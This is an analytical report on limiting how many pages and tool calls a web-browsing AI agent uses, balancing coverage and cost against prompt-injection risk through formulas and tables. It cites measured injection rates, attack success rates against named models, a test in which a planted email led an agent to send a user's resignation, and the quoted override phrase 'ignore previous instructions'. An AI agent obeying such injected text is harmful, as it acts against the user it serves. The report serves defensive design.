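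| Cap on each tool | Agent sees its remaining budget | Correct answers | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the cap from 10 to 100 added 4.7 cents to the cost of each question and produced 2.3 more correct answers per hundred questions. Each extra correct answer therefore cost about $2, compared with an average of 50 cents per correct answer at the lower cap. Chance could explain some of the gain, since accuracy at the cap of 100 varied by about 1.2 points between runs.

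The agent with a cap of 100 used only 14 searches on average, so it usually stopped well below the cap. According to Liu and colleagues, it stopped when it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. It used more than 50 calls on only 0.8% of the questions, so a cap of 50 would have been nearly as good for this agent as no cap.

The last row of the table shows the cheapest improvement. After each tool result, the harness added a short note giving the number of calls used and the number left. With that note and a cap of 10 calls, the agent did as well as an agent with a cap of 100 and no note, at about two-thirds of the cost.

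Searches after the 14th can still turn up useful information. Liu and colleagues also built BATS, a system in which the agent keeps a checklist of the question's clues, tests each proposed answer against them, and then decides whether to continue on the same lead or switch to another. With the same model and the same cap of 100, BATS got 24.6% of the questions right, almost twice as many as the ordinary agent. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass its own check got 18.7%, so the searches after that point were still useful.

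*BrowseMaster* (2025) similarly found that its agent's accuracy on BrowseComp rose with the number of searches, and that hard questions often need at least ten. The agent writes short programs that make many searches at once, averaging about 12 tool calls per step.

The point where gains flatten therefore depends on the agent and the kind of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and even in Liu and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's Deep Research, which was trained for this work, scored 51.5%. A stronger model can probably use a large budget better. BrowseComp questions also each have a single answer, so the results may not apply to open-ended tasks.

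An operator can measure the flattening point by running perhaps 30 typical tasks with a generous cap and recording how many pages each agent had fetched when it found the last fact used in its answer. If that count was below 40 in 95% of the runs, a cap of 40 loses little. The test should use tasks whose answers somebody already knows, because an agent that gives up early will otherwise look efficient.

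### The chance of meeting a hostile page

If a share p of pages is hostile and the agent picks pages independently, the chance that n pages are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Exposure, the chance of meeting at least one hostile page, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one page in a thousand is hostile, exposure is 2% for an agent that reads 20 pages and 63% for one that reads 1,000.

The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption, and the measured rate is far lower. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". After reviewing the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they found injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million.

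| Pages read | Exposure if 1 page in 1,000 is hostile | Exposure at 8 pages per million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8% |

The eight per million is a lower bound. The search could miss instructions in other languages, in images or in unusual wording, and the crawl included little social media. It also couldn't detect a site that shows its instructions only to AI agents, as Ayush Paul's fake coffee shop did.

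However, most of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues counted pose little danger to the operator. The researchers found 15,387 injections, including some from two data sources besides the main crawl. The largest group, with 8,894, was meant to spoil the agent's output, for example by telling it to return random numbers. Thousands were defensive, such as orders not to train on the content or tricks to make a bot reveal itself. About 1,500 were meant to promote a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13, on ten pages, were meant to steal data. Even if all ten pages were in the main crawl, that would be one page in 120 million.

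About half of the injections were also in HTTP headers, the information a server sends before the page itself. Many page fetchers don't pass the headers to the model, so an agent using one would never read those instructions.

A separate scan by Google found much the same mixture of pranks, marketing and simple experiments, with few attempts at theft and little sophistication. One injection was meant to send agents to a second page that streams text endlessly, and a cap on the size of each page would stop this. Google gives no overall rate, but reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, they would triple in a year. They would still be rare, but an operator shouldn't assume that last year's rate will hold.

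### How often an injected instruction works

A hostile page does harm only if its attack succeeds. If an attack succeeds with probability s, each page carries a risk of ps, and the chance that at least one attack succeeds across n pages is roughly 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

Khodayari and colleagues tested this with 100 of the injections they had found. They put each one in a page, gave the page to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. Small open models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, large ones in 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed commercial models in 0.6%.

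The page format made a large difference. With plain text, small models complied with the malicious instruction 8% of the time. The page's code shows when an instruction comes from a hidden element, whereas in plain text it looks like part of the article. Full code is much longer, though, and about a fifth of the runs that used it failed with an error. A snapshot of the page as a browser displays it seems the best compromise, with 1.1% compliance and 3.5% errors. A model may also follow a malicious instruction after identifying it, as happened in six runs.

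Those were ordinary injections from the web, most of them crude, and security testers write much better ones. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 scenarios. That is an excellent result, although the true success rate could still be about 2%. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark.

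Safeguards around the model account for part of the progress. Anthropic tested attacks on Opus 4.5 in a browser, giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts at each scenario. The attacks worked 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. An operator who runs the same model in a homemade harness may not get the lower rate.

Comparable numbers for other companies' models are scarce. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks on its connectors, and that Google had published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3. Without figures for the model and harness in use, it's safer to assume an attack success rate of several percent.

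### Why the pages aren't independent

The exposure formula treats each page like a separate lottery ticket. Real pages aren't like that, and the error can go in either direction.

Hostile pages cluster on a few sites. The 9,676 pages that Khodayari and colleagues found came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts, an average of 34 pages each. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages, 50 from each of 20 sites. If one site in a thousand is hostile on every page, the agent has a 2% chance of meeting a hostile page. If one page in a thousand were hostile independently of the others, the chance would be 63%. The average is one hostile page per run in both cases, but when hostile pages cluster, the agent reads 50 of them in that 2% of runs. A cap on pages per site helps by limiting how many pages the agent reads from one hostile author.

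Most of the injections also reuse the same text, with 54 templates making up 95% of them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at the security firm Forcepoint who take shared templates on several domains as a sign of organised tooling. If a model resists a template once, it will probably resist it on later pages too, but if it fails, it may fail on every page that uses that template.

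In tests, the success rates of repeated attacks differed from the formula's predictions, which assume that attempts are independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time. The table compares the measured and predicted rates for more attempts.

| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
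|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100, presumably because some combinations of task and attack succeed easily and others almost never work, however often the attacker tries. Success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

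The share of hostile pages also depends on where the agent looks. Khodayari and colleagues found the lowest rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates beyond the top 100,000. Rates were also higher for job listings, shopping and web hosting, even among fairly popular sites. An agent usually reads well-known sources first, so its later pages may be both riskier and less informative than its earlier ones. Attackers can also target topics that agents often research, or get an agent that has read one of their pages to follow their links.

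The formula with eight pages per million is probably accurate enough for a popular topic on major sites, but a cautious operator might use a rate ten or a hundred times higher for a search through obscure shops or job boards.

Some of this clustering helps the defence. About two-thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection in that copy. A harness could therefore keep a list of pages and sites where it has seen injections and skip them later, and the list would stay useful for months.

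### When to stop

To balance coverage against exposure, an agent should read the next page if the information it is likely to add is worth more than the resources needed to read it plus the expected harm. The expected harm is the chance that the page is hostile, times the chance that the attack works, times the loss if it does.

These numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose that complete information is worth 100 points and that coverage after n pages is 1 − e^(−n/20), so each page adds about 5% of the information still missing. Reading a page subtracts 0.05 points, and the expected harm from it subtracts another 0.05.

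The value of one more page is the slope of the coverage curve times 100, or 5e^(−n/20). The agent should stop when this falls to 0.10:

1. Set 5e^(−n/20) = 0.10.
2. Divide by 5 to get e^(−n/20) = 0.02.
3. Take logarithms to get n = 20 × ln 50, or about 78 pages.

If the expected harm is ten times higher, each page has to be worth at least 0.55 points. The limit is then 20 × ln(5/0.55), or about 44 pages.

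| Pages read | Coverage | Net value, low harm | Net value, tenfold harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 61.2 | 52.2 |
| 44 | 89% | 84.5 | 64.7 |
| 60 | 95% | 89.0 | 62.0 |
| 78 | 98% | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 89.3 | 44.3 |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 80.0 | −10.0 |

Tenfold harm doesn't cut the number of pages worth fetching to a tenth, because the early pages are valuable enough to justify almost any plausible risk. The table also shows that choosing the exact cap matters much less than having one. An operator who doesn't know which level of harm applies could choose 60 pages and lose only 1.2 points in one case and 2.7 in the other. Without a cap, an agent that reaches 200 pages under tenfold harm has found nearly everything, but the operator would have been better off not starting.

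More generally, if the value is V, the cost and harm per page add up to c, and the curve has k in place of 20, the best number of pages is k × ln(V/(kc)). A few test runs can provide an estimate of k, which is the number of pages it takes to collect half of the information, divided by 0.69. If it takes 14 pages, k is about 20.

Suppose a successful attack would cost the operator $100,000. With eight hostile pages per million ordinary web pages and a success rate of 0.6%, the expected harm is about half a cent per page. This is no more than the cost of reading the page, since each search or page in Liu and colleagues' tests cost about 0.6 cents, including tokens. For a small model that follows 8% of injections, the expected harm rises to about six cents per page, ten times the cost of reading it.

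These estimates probably overstate the danger from the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, since almost none of them aimed at theft. But they understate the danger from targeted attacks, which a scan of the public web can't measure. For an agent with a strong model, no private data and no power to act, cost is likely to be a better reason to cap pages than the risk of attack. That changes if the agent can access a company's email or bank account, because the loss can be much larger and attackers have more reason to target the agent.

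The rule assumes that pages become steadily less useful, which isn't always true. A library's home page contains no opening hours, but it links to the branch pages that do. An agent that judged the home page only by the page's content would stop too early. The value of a page should therefore include the value of the pages it is likely to lead to.

### Fixed caps, adaptive limits and human approval

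The simplest way to apply the rule is a fixed cap, which the operator works out for each type of task and the harness enforces. But the cap is wrong for most individual tasks, since one company may have three suppliers and another 300.

An adaptive limit changes with what the agent finds. Baeza-Yates and Castillo suggested one for crawlers that would use the ratio of new addresses on a site to those already seen to decide how deep to go. This works on sites that don't try to deceive crawlers, but it could fail completely in a crawler trap such as Iocaine, where the steady supply of new addresses would lead the crawler to continue.

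For an agent, it makes more sense to count new facts that the task needs. The harness could stop the agent after a set number of consecutive pages that add none. That number shouldn't be too small, because useful pages can be spread out. The table shows how often a run of useless pages would occur by chance if useful pages were randomly mixed with the rest.

| Share of unread pages that are useful | Next 10 all useless | Next 20 all useless |
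|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |

A limit of ten useless pages in a row would often stop an agent while one page in ten was still useful. A limit of 20 is safer when completeness matters, but the agent then fetches up to 20 useless pages at the end of every task.

The agent can also estimate its coverage by comparing the results of two different searches, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 40 suppliers and another finds 30, with 24 in both. The first search found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%, so it probably found about 80% of all suppliers, which puts the total at around 50. Together the two searches found 46, or 92%, and the agent might reasonably stop. This estimate of coverage tends to be too high, because both searches find the well-known suppliers and miss the obscure ones.

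BATS is another form of adaptive limit. Its checks let the agent abandon a poor lead and use the remaining calls on a better one, and most of its gain over the ordinary agent seems to come from using the budget differently. But BATS relies on a model's decisions, which a hostile page can influence. A site can also influence a limit based on counting new facts, since an endless one like Silvers's archive would keep supplying them. An adaptive limit should therefore only be able to end a task early, under a fixed cap that no page can raise.

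A person can approve a higher cap when a task needs it. In the invented example, the harness might pause the agent at 44 pages until someone approves continuing to 78, which would raise estimated coverage from 89% to 98%. A person is usually better placed than the harness to decide whether a task needs the extra 9 percentage points, as a list of product recalls would and a market overview would not.

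People are much worse at judging whether the next pages are safe. About 87% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' data were invisible to someone viewing the site in a browser. The harness should write the approval request from its own counts, because a compromised model could write a very persuasive one. If the request comes up every ten pages, people will click through it, as they do with link warnings. An operator can expect someone to properly consider about one request per task, and it should come when the value of further pages becomes doubtful. Agents that run overnight have nobody to ask, so they need to stop at the first cap and save their work.

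| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Routine tasks of similar size | Too low for some tasks and too high for others |
| Stopping after a run of useless pages | Lists of unknown length | A hostile site can keep supplying "new" facts |
| Human approval for more | Tasks where completeness matters | Slow, and people stop reading the requests |

### If the first page is hostile

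If the first page an agent reads is hostile, a page cap can't stop some attacks, such as a leak that puts private data straight into an address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a similar example. In a test, a user asked an agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent found a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. A limit on web requests wouldn't have prevented that, but a confirmation step before sending email might have. OpenAI recommends checking confirmation requests carefully, keeping the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and giving it narrow instructions.

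However, most of the risk usually comes from pages after the first. If one page in a thousand is hostile and the agent reads 50 independent pages, it has a 4.9% chance of reading at least one hostile page, and the first page accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of that. A lower page cap removes much of the rest. The first page is the main risk only when a task starts from an untrusted link, such as one in a stranger's email, because then the attacker has chosen that page.

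A cap also limits the damage a successful attack can do. OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent and found that it could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. Such an attack can't finish if the harness stops the agent after ten steps, as long as the cap counts every action and not just page fetches. Leaking much data through the agent's choice of links also takes many requests, so a cap limits that too.

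Finally, each page an agent reads from a hostile site gives the attacker another chance to try a different wording. Attacks on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% with ten, though reading ten pages from the same site in one run isn't quite the same as facing ten separate attempts in a test. A cap of three pages on any site the user didn't name would give the attacker far fewer chances, and the agent could still read widely by visiting more sites.
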